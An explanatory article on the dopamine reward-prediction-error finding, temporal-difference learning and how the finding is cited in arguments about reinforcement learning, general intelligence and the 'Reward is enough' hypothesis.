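# The dopamine prediction-error finding as evidence in arguments about reward-driven AI

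## Dopamine, prediction error and reinforcement learning

Dopamine is a chemical messenger that certain neurons release to alter the activity of others. In mammals, most of these neurons lie in two small regions of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra, and their fibres run to areas that govern motivation, movement and choice. During the 1990s, researchers noticed that the firing of dopamine neurons in monkeys rose and fell much like the error term in temporal-difference (TD) learning, a computer science algorithm by which a machine learns to predict reward. The algorithm's inventors developed it in the 1980s without knowing that dopamine neurons behave this way. People have since cited the match in arguments about artificial intelligence, and readers need a few terms to follow those arguments.

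### The vocabulary of reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning which actions to take from the rewards that follow them. The learner has no correct answers to copy, so it tries actions, and a learning rule strengthens or weakens its tendency to repeat them according to a number called the reward. A reward function computes this number from events. For a game-playing program, a programmer writes the function, which might give 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. In animals, the counterpart of the number is an innate evaluative signal in the brain, and the genome largely sets the reward function.

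In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) define reward as the positive value that a creature ascribes to an object, an act or an internal state. They note that the same stimulus can be worth more or less to an animal depending on the animal's condition and past. Neuroscientists often use "reward" more loosely, for the drop of juice or the piece of apple. Distinguishing the juice from the signal it triggers is useful here because the equations below contain only the signal.

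The same authors use a rat in a maze to introduce two more terms. At each junction the rat can turn several ways, and a wrong turn may not show itself as a mistake until many steps later, at a dead end. Which of its choices should the rat change? Engineers call this the temporal credit assignment problem. One solution gives the rat two things to work on. Its policy is the rule, learned or fixed, by which it chooses actions: at this junction, go left. The value of a place in the maze is the total future reward that the rat predicts from there, provided it keeps to its policy. With a decent estimate of value at every junction, the rat need not wait for the dead end. A turn that takes it from a promising place to an unpromising one was probably a bad turn, and the drop in value is available at once. ("Values" in the plural usually means something else in debates about AI, namely what an agent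 cares about.)

Self-supervised learning also uses prediction errors, so it can be confused with reinforcement learning. A self-supervised learner predicts parts of its input from other parts, without rewards or labels. For example, a language model learns to predict the next word of a text, and its errors concern the words. A TD learner instead predicts reward, and its error is a single number that doesn't indicate which feature of the world caused it.

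### The temporal-difference error

One reason psychologists based theories of learning on errors was an experimental effect called blocking. A rat first learns that a light precedes food. The experimenter then presents the light together with a sound, and food again follows. Afterwards the rat behaves as if it expects food after the light but not after the sound, even though food followed the sound every time. Schultz and colleagues explain this in terms of prediction. The light already fully predicted the food, so the sound added no information and the rat learned nothing about it. The Rescorla–Wagner rule, a psychological model from 1972, expresses this idea by making learning depend on the difference between a trial's outcome and the prediction. However, it treats each trial as a single event, so it cannot represent when things happen within the trial. The computer scientists Richard Sutton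 and Andrew Barto extended the idea in temporal-difference (TD) learning, which calculates prediction errors from moment to moment.

The quantity that a TD learner tries to predict is the expected sum of all the rewards still to come:

V = expected value of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

The subscripts count time steps from the present. The learner could wait for the end of the trial, add up what it got and correct every prediction it had made along the way, but then it would have to remember all of them. TD learning avoids the wait by using a condition of consistency. If the predictions are right, the value of the present state must equal, on average, the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Any mismatch is an error, and the learner can compute it one step later:

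δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the state the learner is leaving and s′ ("s prime") is the state it enters. The reward that arrives on the way is r. V(s) and V(s′) are the learner's current predictions of total future reward from each state. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less: at 0.9, each further step of delay takes off a tenth, and at 1 delay makes no difference. The result, δ (delta), is the TD error. It is one kind of reward prediction error (RPE), the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward that the learner had predicted. To learn, the learner moves its old prediction a fraction of the way towards the new evidence:

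V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The fraction α (alpha) is the learning rate. The definition includes "newly expected" because the error can be positive even when no reward has arrived, if V(s′) is higher than V(s).

### Three trials by hand

The smallest case that shows the effect has a cue, a delay and then a reward of 1, after which the trial ends and there is nothing more to predict. Here γ is 1, α is 0.5, and every prediction starts at 0. The learner cannot foresee when the cue will appear, so the state before it keeps a value of 0.

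On the first trial, the prediction error is 0 until the reward arrives. The error is then 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the learner raises its prediction for the delay state by half of that, to 0.5. Its prediction for the cue state stays at 0, because both predictions were still 0 when it moved from the cue to the delay.

On the second trial, the learner moves from a cue state worth 0 to a delay state worth 0.5. The move itself produces an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, which raises V(cue) to 0.25. The error at the reward is now 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, half what it was on the first trial, and it raises V(delay) to 0.75.

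On the third trial, the cue's appearance produces an error of 0.25, because the learner moves from a state worth 0 to one worth 0.25. The move from cue to delay produces an error of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and the error at the reward has shrunk to 0.25.

| Trial | Error as the cue appears | Error from cue to delay | Error at the time of reward | V(cue) afterwards | V(delay) afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
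| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| After long training | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Trained, reward omitted | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |

With more trials, both predictions approach 1. The error at the reward shrinks to 0 and the error at the cue grows to 1, so the surprise moves from the reward to its earliest sign. If the experimenter then withholds the reward, the learner leaves a delay state with a predicted value of 1, receives nothing and expects nothing more, so the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. This negative error occurs exactly when the reward was due, even though nothing happened at that moment.

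### The recordings

Wolfram Schultz's laboratory had been recording from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys since the 1980s. In one task, a monkey learned to touch a lever after a small light came on and received a drop of fruit juice for a correct touch. The 1997 article presents three recordings, which match the first row and the last two rows of the table.

Before the monkey had learned anything about the task, the neuron fired a short burst just after juice arrived without warning. After several days of training, the neuron fired its burst when the light came on and did not react to the juice. When the trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neuron still fired at the light, but more than a second later, when the juice would have come, its firing fell well below its background rate. No external event marked that time, so the monkey's brain must have kept track of it.

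Schultz and colleagues reported that 55 to 80 per cent of dopamine neurons showed each response. The bursts did not differ between apple and juice. Puffs of air to the hand and drops of salt water in the mouth did not trigger bursts, which suggested that they signalled reward in particular. However, new stimuli with no obvious value could also trigger bursts the first few times they were presented.

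The theory that explains these recordings had appeared a year earlier. Read Montague recalls that journals rejected it seven times, according to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society. In *A Framework for Mesencephalic Dopamine Systems Based on Predictive Hebbian Learning*, Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996) proposed that rises and dips in dopamine release around its baseline convey reward prediction errors to the rest of the brain. A neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, so a negative error has to appear as a dip below baseline. In their model, a small group of dopamine neurons receives one input carrying reward and another carrying the moment-to-moment change in the cortex's predictions. The neurons add the two and broadcast the sum. Where the signal arrives, it strengthens or weakens the connections that were active just before, which is a biological version of the learning rule above.

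They simulated Schultz's light-and-juice task, and over about 60 trials the model's error moved from the juice to the light. Midway through, the error was spread in small amounts across the interval between light and juice, like the 0.5 in the table's third column. They suggested that changes this small might not show up in the firing of real neurons, which would make the response seem to jump from juice to light.

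A more demanding comparison used two lights, the first showing the monkey which lever to press and the second signaling when to press it. After training, the neurons did not respond to the second light when it always followed the first by exactly one second, but they did respond when the gap varied at random between 1.5 and 3.5 seconds. The second light predicted juice in both cases, so neurons that simply fired at predictors of juice should have responded in both. Prediction error accounts for the difference because the second light gave new information only when its timing was random. The simulation by Montague and colleagues reproduced this difference.

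One of the 1996 model's predictions was only partly correct. The model implied that if juice came early, the neurons would burst at the new time and then dip at the usual one. In later experiments from Schultz's laboratory, reported in a note in the 1997 article, juice that arrived half a second early produced the burst but no dip at the usual time. Montague and colleagues had warned that the dip depended on how their model represented time, so the failure counts more against that representation than against the error signal. The representation was a convenience in any case. It gives the brain a separate internal marker for every moment after the light, and according to the 1997 article, virtually nothing was known about how a brain might do this.

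A signal that looks like a teaching signal may or may not teach. In 1997 the case that dopamine does teach rested on older, less precise evidence. Rats will press a bar to stimulate the pathways associated with dopamine neurons, often in preference to food, and animals on drugs that block dopamine receptors learn more slowly to press a bar for a food pellet. The account has nonetheless lasted. A recent handbook chapter, *The dopamine reward prediction error signal* (2025), still describes the two-way error signal as the fastest and strongest dopamine response, but now includes a smaller one-way response just before it. Other researchers have since challenged the interpretation itself.

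Two features of the theory affect what one can infer from it. Schultz and colleagues note that behavioural data on how animals learn predictions originally inspired the TD algorithm, so the algorithm and the brain were never wholly independent. The surprise was finding a term from a model of behaviour in the firing of single cells. The theory also gives the brain only a single number, which Schultz and colleagues acknowledged in 1997 can do little alone. A learner that cannot tell which stimulus caused a change in the signal may learn the wrong thing, such as approaching food when it is thirsty. They expected other brain systems to supply the detail.

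### Reward, error and pleasure

The theory and the later evidence distinguish things that everyday talk of a "dopamine hit" treats as one. The first distinction is between reward and prediction error. In the fully trained row of the table, the reward is 0 and the error is 1 when the cue appears. When the reward arrives, it is still 1, but the error is 0. If dopamine carries the error, a monkey that gets exactly the juice it expected has no burst of dopamine when the juice arrives.

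The equation has no term for pleasure. In the 1980s, many neuroscientists thought that dopamine was the brain's pleasure signal. Kent Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, recalls believing this too, and quotes the neuroscientist Roy Wise, who described dopamine signals as turning into "pleasure, euphoria, and 'yumminess'". Berridge's experiments on rats changed his mind. Rats, much like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so experimenters can judge something like enjoyment from a rat's face without making it work for a reward. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, review the experiments that followed. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant regions never ate, drank or pursued any reward of their own accord, but they still licked their lips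 normally when experimenters put sugar solution into their mouths.

Studies in humans support the same conclusion. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, gave sugar and milkshakes normal liking ratings, even when they were apathetic about getting them. In another experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They reported feeling nothing from either and believed both were placebos, but they pressed the cocaine button more, so something had strengthened that action without any pleasure they could report.

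Robinson and Berridge conclude that dopamine drives "wanting", a pull towards rewards and their cues, but not "liking". This claim concerns motivation in the moment, whereas the prediction-error claim concerns learning. A single signal could do both jobs, and the 1990s papers already described it as doing so. Montague and colleagues tested the idea with a card game in which the pay from two decks depended on how often the player had recently picked deck A. In their model, the error signal influenced each choice as well as correcting the predictions. The model settled on choosing deck A 30 to 41 per cent of the time, although choosing it about 80 per cent of the time would have earned the most in the long run. Most people in a preliminary experiment settled at a similar rate. A learner shaped by reward at every step can therefore fail to learn the behaviour that would bring it the most reward.

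### Two uses of the finding

People use the dopamine result in two ways in arguments about AI. The first is as evidence about what RL can achieve. Brains are the only known example of general intelligence, so if they learn by something close to an algorithm that engineers can run, that is a reason to think RL could bring machines much closer to general intelligence.

Another argument concerns what an agent trained by reinforcement learning will want. Some writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, take humans as evidence that reward can shape what a learner cares about without becoming the thing it cares about. Others expect a capable enough learner to work out what its reward depends on and pursue that. In popular remarks published by the British Neuroscience Association, Schultz himself described dopamine neurons as "like little devils in our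 brain that drive us towards more rewards", which is closer to the second view. His recordings are compatible with either view, because an error signal of the right shape could train a policy regardless of what that policy ended up aiming at.

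## The brain as evidence that reinforcement learning can scale

In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017), four researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, argue for using brains as a guide to building intelligent machines. They reason that there are a vast number of possible designs for such a machine, and that probably very few would reach human-level general intelligence. They think engineers should study how the human brain works because it is "the only existing proof that such an intelligence is even possible".

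Hassabis and colleagues expect engineers to benefit from neuroscience in two ways. One is inspiration, when engineers try a mechanism that neuroscientists have discovered in the brain. DeepMind's Atari-playing program DQN, for instance, stores past experiences and learns from them again later, an idea that came from theories of how the brain's memory systems interact. The other is validation, when neuroscientists find that the brain uses an algorithm engineers already know. Hassabis and colleagues count such a finding as "strong support for its plausibility as an integral component" of a general intelligence.

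One argument treats findings about the brain as practical advice about where to spend effort. If an algorithm performs worse than engineers had hoped, but neuroscientists can see that it is central to how the brain works, a renewed effort to make it work in machines will probably pay off. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (Botvinick, Wang and colleagues, 2020) recounts a case that fits. In the early 1990s, a program called TD-Gammon used temporal-difference (TD) errors to train a neural network, and it learned to play backgammon competitively with top human players. On other problems the same combination disappointed, because the networks' performance often collapsed or stopped improving. It did not work reliably until DQN in 2013. An engineer who had read the dopamine papers of the 1990s as a reason to persist would have been right, although this is one case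 picked with hindsight.

The argument doesn't require a machine to copy the brain in detail. Hassabis and colleagues call biological plausibility "a guide, not a strict requirement". They care much more about what the brain computes and by what procedure than about how neurons carry it out. An engineer can therefore accept that brains and computers adjust their connections in quite different ways and still think that both use TD learning.

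### What the 2017 review says about dopamine

The review discusses TD learning twice, first in its history of AI, where Hassabis and colleagues trace it to research on animals, particularly on an effect called second-order conditioning. An animal learns that a bell precedes food, and then that a light precedes the bell. It begins to respond to the light, even though food has never directly followed it. TD learning explains this because the step from the light to the already valued bell produces a positive error. Hassabis and colleagues write that TD methods later supplied core technology for robot control and for expert play at backgammon and Go.

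The paper discusses dopamine much later, in a passage on what AI has given to neuroscience. It reports that the signals of dopamine neurons bear "a striking resemblance" to TD errors, takes this as neural evidence that the brain implements a form of TD learning, and concludes that the two fields can help each other in a "virtuous circle". The passage doesn't say that dopamine makes RL a likely route to general intelligence. That conclusion also requires the paper's general rule about validation, which is that an algorithm the brain uses is a plausible part of a general intelligence. The rule would apply to TD learning because engineers already had the algorithm when neuroscientists found it in the brain.

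However, TD learning is an awkward example of validation because research on animal behaviour inspired it. A cleaner test would use an algorithm that engineers developed to improve their programs and neuroscientists then looked for in the brain.

The rule makes RL plausible as a component, which is a much weaker claim than the thesis that reward is enough to produce general intelligence. Hassabis and colleagues say that the brain has distinct systems for memory, language and control, and does not learn by one global principle in a uniform network. Botvinick and colleagues describe two problems that arise when reward alone shapes a network's internal representations. Rewards are often rare. A chess program, for example, gets one per game, which gives it little information about its opening moves. The representations may also suit only the tasks the program was trained on. Engineers often add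 self-supervised learning to deal with both problems.

Both reviews cite meta-reinforcement learning to explain how a slow process driven by a single number could contribute to quick, flexible thinking. Researchers train a recurrent network, one whose activity can carry information forward in time, on a long series of related tasks. Each task typically offers two options that pay out with different unknown probabilities. The training gradually changes the network's connections. After enough tasks, the researchers can freeze the connections and the network still adapts to a new pair of options, because its changing activity now works as a second, faster learning algorithm. Botvinick and colleagues report that this could explain a range of puzzling findings about dopamine and the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning and control. On this account, dopamine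 need not drive every act of learning directly, since it could train a network that learns faster.

Their review mostly uses deep RL (RL with deep neural networks) as a source of hypotheses about the brain. They discuss only briefly what neuroscience can do for AI, saying that deep RL is unfinished and that brain research could influence it. They also caution that many deep RL techniques are biologically implausible.

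### Many predictions instead of one

The best candidate for a cleaner test is distributional reinforcement learning, in which a program learns the whole range of rewards that might follow instead of their average. AI researchers developed it. In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (2020), Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, including Hassabis and Botvinick, reported that it can at least double the performance of deep learning systems. They then looked for signs of it in dopamine neurons.

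Ordinary TD learning gives good and bad surprises equal weight, so its prediction settles at the average reward. Distributional TD learning keeps many predictions of the same reward. Each prediction Vᵢ has its own error δᵢ and two learning rates, one for good surprises and one for bad:

Vᵢ ← Vᵢ + αᵢ⁺δᵢ if δᵢ is positive

Vᵢ ← Vᵢ + αᵢ⁻δᵢ if δᵢ is zero or negative

Suppose a cue precedes a reward of either 0 or 10, with equal probability. One unit learns four times as fast from good surprises as from bad ones, with learning rates α⁺ = 0.08 and α⁻ = 0.02. If its prediction is 8, a reward of 10 raises the prediction by 0.08 × 2 = 0.16, and a reward of 0 lowers it by 0.02 × 8 = 0.16. These changes cancel on average, so the prediction settles around 8. If the two learning rates are swapped, it settles around 2.

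| Unit | α⁺ | α⁻ | Prediction when reward is 0 or 10 | Prediction when reward is always 5 | Error if the 0-or-10 unit receives 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pessimistic | 0.02 | 0.08 | 2 | 5 | +3 |
| Balanced | 0.05 | 0.05 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Optimistic | 0.08 | 0.02 | 8 | 5 | −3 |

An ordinary TD learner predicts 5 whether the reward is a gamble between 0 and 10 or a certain 5. The three units can distinguish these cases because their predictions spread out for the gamble and coincide for the certain reward. The ratio α⁺/(α⁺ + α⁻) determines which statistic of the distribution a unit learns. At 0.5 it learns the mean, and at higher or lower ratios it learns other statistics called expectiles, which are related to the mean as quantiles are to the median. With enough units, one can reconstruct the shape of the distribution from the expectiles.

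The last column contains the prediction for the brain. If dopamine neurons work this way, the same reward should make some of them fire faster and others slower. Each neuron should have its own reversal point, the reward size at which its response changes from a dip to a burst. Under the standard theory, all the neurons share one prediction, so they should all reverse at the same reward size.

Dabney and colleagues looked for this in recordings that a Harvard laboratory had already made from the ventral tegmental area of mice. In one task, six mice received one of seven amounts of water, chosen at random: 0.1, 0.3, 1.2, 2.5, 5, 10 or 20 microlitres. The reversal points of the 40 dopamine neurons differed widely, with some falling between the two smallest amounts and others between the two largest. When the mice received 5 microlitres, 13 of the 40 neurons fired significantly above their background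 rate and 10 fired significantly below it.

Random noise could also make neurons look different, so the researchers split the data in half at random. A neuron's reversal point in one half predicted its reversal point in the other (a correlation of 0.58), which noise would not produce. Differences between mice couldn't explain the pattern either, because in the mouse with the most recorded cells, 5 microlitres raised firing in 6 of 16 neurons and lowered it in 5 others.

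A second task, with five other mice, varied the probability of reward instead of its size. Each of three smells signalled a 10, 50 or 90 per cent probability of water. In 10 of 31 dopamine neurons, the response to the 50 per cent smell was significantly closer to the response to the 90 per cent smell than it was in the average neuron. In 9 others, it was significantly closer to the response to the 10 per cent smell. About 3 of the 31 neurons would be expected to differ this much in either direction by chance.

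The theory also explains why the neurons should differ. A neuron that amplifies positive errors more than negative ones should have a higher reversal point, and the recordings showed a strong correlation between this asymmetry and the reversal point. The researchers then treated each neuron's reversal point and asymmetry as an expectile and calculated which distribution of rewards would produce the whole set. The calculated distribution had several of the same peaks as the actual distribution of water amounts. The same calculation on a simulated ordinary TD learner did not recover that shape.

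This is impressive for a theory developed to improve game-playing programs. None of these effects follows from the standard theory, and earlier researchers had seen such differences between neurons but made little of them. One early study of reward probability mentioned them only in a footnote. The evidence has limits, though. The decoding pools 40 neurons from six animals, and the analysis leaves out the first 200 milliseconds of each response, when the neurons fired a burst for every amount. The mice also already knew the task, so the researchers inferred unequal learning from unequal firing without observing it directly. Later recordings from the primate anterior cingulate cortex help with this last point. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (2024) reports the same link between asymmetry and prediction there, and also that individual neurons consistently differ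 in how fast they learn from positive and negative errors.

In *Nature*, Dabney and colleagues conclude that they have strong evidence for distributional RL in the brain, and they discuss possible connections with addiction and depression. They draw no conclusion in the main text about how to build AI. Two of them, Dabney and Kurth-Nelson (2020), do so in *Dopamine and temporal difference learning*, an article for DeepMind's website. They write that the discovery "validates distributional reinforcement learning" and increases their confidence that AI research is on the right track, because the most intelligent entity they know of already uses the algorithm. This nearly repeats the validation argument of 2017. They also claim more than the paper does, because they treat strong evidence from mice as a settled fact about "the brain".

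### Size and delay

Ordinary TD learning also loses information about time. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives in two steps has the same value as an immediate reward of 0.81. A learner with only that value can't tell them apart. A second prediction with a discount factor of 0.6 separates them, because the delayed reward's value falls to 0.36 while the immediate one's stays at 0.81. With enough discount factors, a learner can recover how much reward to expect at each future moment.

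In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) first tested whether learning with several discount factors helps artificial agents. In one simulation, an agent moved along a track of 15 positions, with a reward whose size and timing changed between episodes. A second network then used the values produced by TD learning for tasks such as predicting when the reward would come, regardless of its size. Agents with three discount factors (0.6, 0.9 and 0.99) were more accurate on these tasks than agents with one. They could also reproduce the hyperbolic discounting typical of people and animals, in which value drops quickly over short delays and more slowly over long ones.

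The researchers then recorded 50 dopamine neurons in eight mice. Each of four smells signaled that water would arrive after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. The neurons differed in how steeply their response to the smell fell as the delay grew, as if each had its own discount factor. The researchers could estimate when the water was due from the neurons' combined responses, and their estimates were better than those from a model with a single discount factor. A neuron's discount factor in this task correlated with the one it had in a second task, so it seems to be a lasting property of the cell. Masset told Harvard's molecular and cellular biology department that scientists had previously taken this variability for noise.

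Masset and colleagues conclude that their results suggest new ways to design more efficient RL algorithms. That is closer to inspiration than to validation, although they note that earlier AI work had already found advantages in learning at several timescales. AlphaGalileo's press release, *An algorithm reveals how our brain is motivated*, overstates the match by quoting a claim that the algorithm's results "matched perfectly" with the recordings. The paper's comparison shows only that a range of discount factors describes the neurons better than a single one.

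A companion result combines reward size and delay. Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025), in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, object that ordinary TD learning discards useful information about the rewards an animal has experienced. Sousa (2024), in a thesis on the same work, presents time-magnitude RL, an algorithm that learns how likely each combination of size and delay is. Such a learner could distinguish a world where large rewards come late from one where they come early, even if each size and each delay were equally common in both. The 2025 paper's supplementary table lists 43 identified dopamine neurons from six mice.

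In a release from the Champalimaud Foundation (2025), the Lisbon institute where most of the team worked, co-author Joseph Paton describes the neurons as encoding "a probabilistic map" of when a reward might arrive and how big it might be. The team also found that the map predicted the animals' anticipatory behaviour and that the neurons adjusted when rewards usually came late. The release calls computing a reward distribution "a core principle of modern AI systems", which is an exaggeration because distributional RL is one family of RL algorithms and many AI systems don't use it.

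These studies compare patterns of firing with an algorithm's output. A more direct test is to stimulate the circuit and measure how it responds. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) describes experiments that stimulated neurons in the nucleus accumbens, an area that receives dopamine and sends signals back to the dopamine neurons. The dopamine response closely followed γV(s′) − V(s), the part of the TD error that compares successive predictions, with γ below 1. Dopamine release also strengthened the same accumbens neurons' responses to whatever the animal had just sensed. The authors conclude that the calculation is built into the wiring. If they are right, the claim that the brain runs TD learning no longer depends only on the similarity between neural firing and an algorithm's output.

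### The Turing Award and the value of emotions

By 2025, the dopamine match had entered official accounts of AI's history. On 5 March, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2025) gave Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for developing the foundations of RL. The announcement calls RL one of the most important approaches to creating intelligent systems. It adds that a technology partly inspired by neuroscience has "returned the favor", because RL algorithms from AI give the best explanations of many findings about dopamine in the human brain. The single-neuron recordings described so far come from monkeys and mice, so the word "human" goes beyond that evidence. NSF, the US government's science funding agency, went further and wrote that later experiments had confirmed that TD learning accurately describes how dopamine influences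 learning from reward. Neither statement argues that dopamine shows what RL can achieve in machines, but readers could easily infer it because each praises RL as technology and as brain science within a few paragraphs.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later founded Safe Superintelligence, made a different argument from biology in November 2025. In the interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him what in human learning corresponds to the early training of AI models. Sutskever recalled reading about a man whose brain damage had taken away his emotions. The man spoke well and could solve puzzles, but he needed hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Patel suggested that the man had lost something like a value function, the part of an RL system that predicts future reward, and Sutskever agreed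 that emotions should be something of that sort.

Sutskever's reasoning starts from the same credit assignment problem that the rat faces in the maze. In the simplest way of training language models with RL, a model might take thousands of steps before a grader scores its answer, and it learns nothing until then. A value function would let it learn sooner, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Sutskever thinks that people have an unusually robust value function, with a few exceptions such as addiction. It lets a teenager learn to drive in about ten hours, because the teenager can feel how badly the driving is going without a teacher's score. Patel objected that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had found it hard to learn the value of a half-finished solution. Sutskever replied that this showed a lack of faith in deep learning.

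The comparison is looser than the dopamine evidence. It rests on everyday observation and the case of one patient, recalled from memory. It also concerns value itself, whereas dopamine neurons seem to carry the error that corrects value. Sutskever suggests that evolution hard-coded how emotions influence people's value functions, and anything hard-coded resembles a reward function more than a learned prediction. He also said that value functions did not play a very prominent role in AI at the time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that distributions of value are one of its core principles.

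Sutskever expected value functions to make RL more efficient, but said that anything one can do with a value function "you can do without, just more slowly". He thought the more basic problem was that AI models generalized far worse than people. People learn quickly and robustly, and he took that as proof that a machine could too, much as Hassabis and colleagues had used the brain in 2017. He thought some principle of machine learning must explain how people learn this way, but declined to say what he believed it was.

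## The claim that reward is enough

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) make a much stronger claim for reward than Sutskever does. The four DeepMind researchers, who include Richard Sutton, hypothesize that an agent's intelligence, with all its associated abilities, "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward" in the environment where the agent acts. The agent's objective is to maximize some running total of reward, such as a discounted sum.

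Researchers have more often given each ability a separate goal. They might score perception by how many objects a program labels correctly, and language by how well it parses sentences. Silver and colleagues want one goal to account for all these abilities. Their first example is a squirrel whose reward is relief from hunger. To keep hunger low, it must recognize good nuts, handle them, choose where to hide them and remember the places. It may also need to bluff so that other squirrels don't steal its store. The second is a kitchen robot with a reward for cleanliness. It must tell clean utensils from dirty ones, follow conversation well enough to predict the next mess, and persuade young children to make less of it.

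Silver and colleagues think a single goal explains more than a list of goals does. For example, a separate goal for perception might describe an animal's ability to distinguish crocodiles from logs, but the reward explains why the animal makes that distinction.

### From explaining abilities to producing them

The first of the paper's two claims is about behaviour. If an animal cannot do well in its environment without memory, then any behaviour that earns the most reward there must involve memory. This is true almost by definition, however the animal got the ability. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn about lions, so evolution must have supplied the knowledge.

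The second claim, which Silver and colleagues call a conjecture, is that a powerful enough agent, learning by trial and error to increase its reward in a rich enough environment, would acquire whatever abilities it keeps needing there, up to general intelligence. Only this claim would give engineers a way to build such a machine, and it doesn't follow from the first. The best possible squirrel remembers where its nuts are, but a squirrel that starts with no memory for places might never develop one. Learners can also settle for a habit that earns a moderate reward, as most people did in Montague and colleagues' card game.

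Silver and colleagues support their claim with examples and offer no theoretical guarantee. The main example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Its reward was 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. From that reward alone, it discovered new opening sequences and learned to play safe when ahead. Earlier researchers had treated these as separate problems. The same algorithm learned a different set of skills when it played chess. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that such environments are far narrower than the ones animals face.

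"Reward Is Enough" never mentions dopamine. It mentions brains only in passing, for instance when it describes the squirrel's brain as a system that receives sensations and sends out motor commands. Its closest approach to the dopamine finding is a remark that one might expect to find methods for maximizing reward in natural intelligence, but it cites no dopamine study there. Its argument from biology is much more general. Animals in complicated environments have many abilities, which help them get what they need.

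The argument would therefore be just as strong if the dopamine finding turned out to be wrong. By the reasoning of Hassabis and colleagues, though, the finding could still make the conjecture about learning more plausible.

### Which reward, and how much experience?

One objection is that the hypothesis is trivial. A programmer who wants a machine to recognize objects can reward it for recognizing objects, and reward would then count as "enough". TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) contains a blunt version of this objection, which is that the claim is so vague that it is almost meaningless, and that its proponents support it by repeating that known solutions are consistent with it.

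Silver and colleagues anticipated the objection that a suitably chosen reward can encode any behaviour. They agree, but say they are making a much stronger claim, that abilities will emerge from rewards nobody designed to produce them. They imagine an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect a great many, it might have to find beaches, understand tides, persuade people to help, invent machinery for quarrying and shaping pebbles, and eventually found a corporation. On this view, the choice of reward hardly matters, because maximising even a simple reward in a complex world requires many abilities.

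This answer makes the hypothesis substantial but much harder to support. The pebble story describes what a very successful collector would need, and no agent has learned those things from collecting pebbles. Teaching slides from McGill University present the paper more modestly, as a thought experiment about whether pursuing reward could serve as one general formulation of the problem. That reading is easier to accept, but it gives an engineer no reason to expect success.

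Another difficulty is that an agent might need more experience than any lifetime or computer could supply. Silver and colleagues reply that a good learner need not rely on the reward signal alone, because it can also learn a value function, build a model of its surroundings and plan with it, or watch what other agents do. Temporal-difference learning supports their case here, although they treat it as an engineering method and don't discuss the biology. They don't estimate how much experience would suffice, and say that the speed of learning will depend on the environment, the algorithm and the algorithm's built-in assumptions.

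### One number for several aims

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that maximizing reward might explain intelligence but deny that the reward can be a single number, or scalar. They prefer a vector, which has one number for each aim. An animal has to manage hunger, thirst, pain and its relations with others, and a self-driving car has to trade travel time against energy use and the risk of harm.

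Silver and colleagues had said that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighting rules out some reasonable choices. Suppose three driving plans score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for safety and speed. A passenger might well want the third. But if the weights add up to 1, the third plan always scores 4 and one of the others always scores at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the balanced plan.

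This rules out weighted sums, but other formulas can also produce a single number. If the reward at the end of the trip is the lower of the two scores, the plans earn 0, 0 and 4, and the balanced plan wins. A strict ranking of aims, in which speed matters only between equally safe plans, is harder to capture in a single number. However heavily a designer weights safety, a large enough gain in speed will outweigh a tiny loss of safety. Vamplew and colleagues are right that one number cannot represent such a ranking in general. How much this matters depends on how many people rank their aims this way, and most people accept some small risk to save time.

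Vamplew and colleagues also argue that vector rewards have practical advantages. An agent that tracks each aim separately can adapt almost immediately when its priorities change, and it can explain a bad decision by showing which aim it sacrificed. They also argue that maximizing a single reward is a special case of pursuing multiple objectives, since a vector can have just one entry, whereas Silver and colleagues treat the single reward as the general case.

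Vamplew and colleagues, who criticize the claim, object to treating dopamine as the brain's single reward signal because it seems to carry a prediction error, which is a different thing. They add that even if one chemical carries the error, it drives learning in many domains and for many innate aims. They also describe a possible "common currency" for value in the prefrontal cortex, whose exchange rate varies with the animal's condition. Food, for example, is worth more to a hungry animal.

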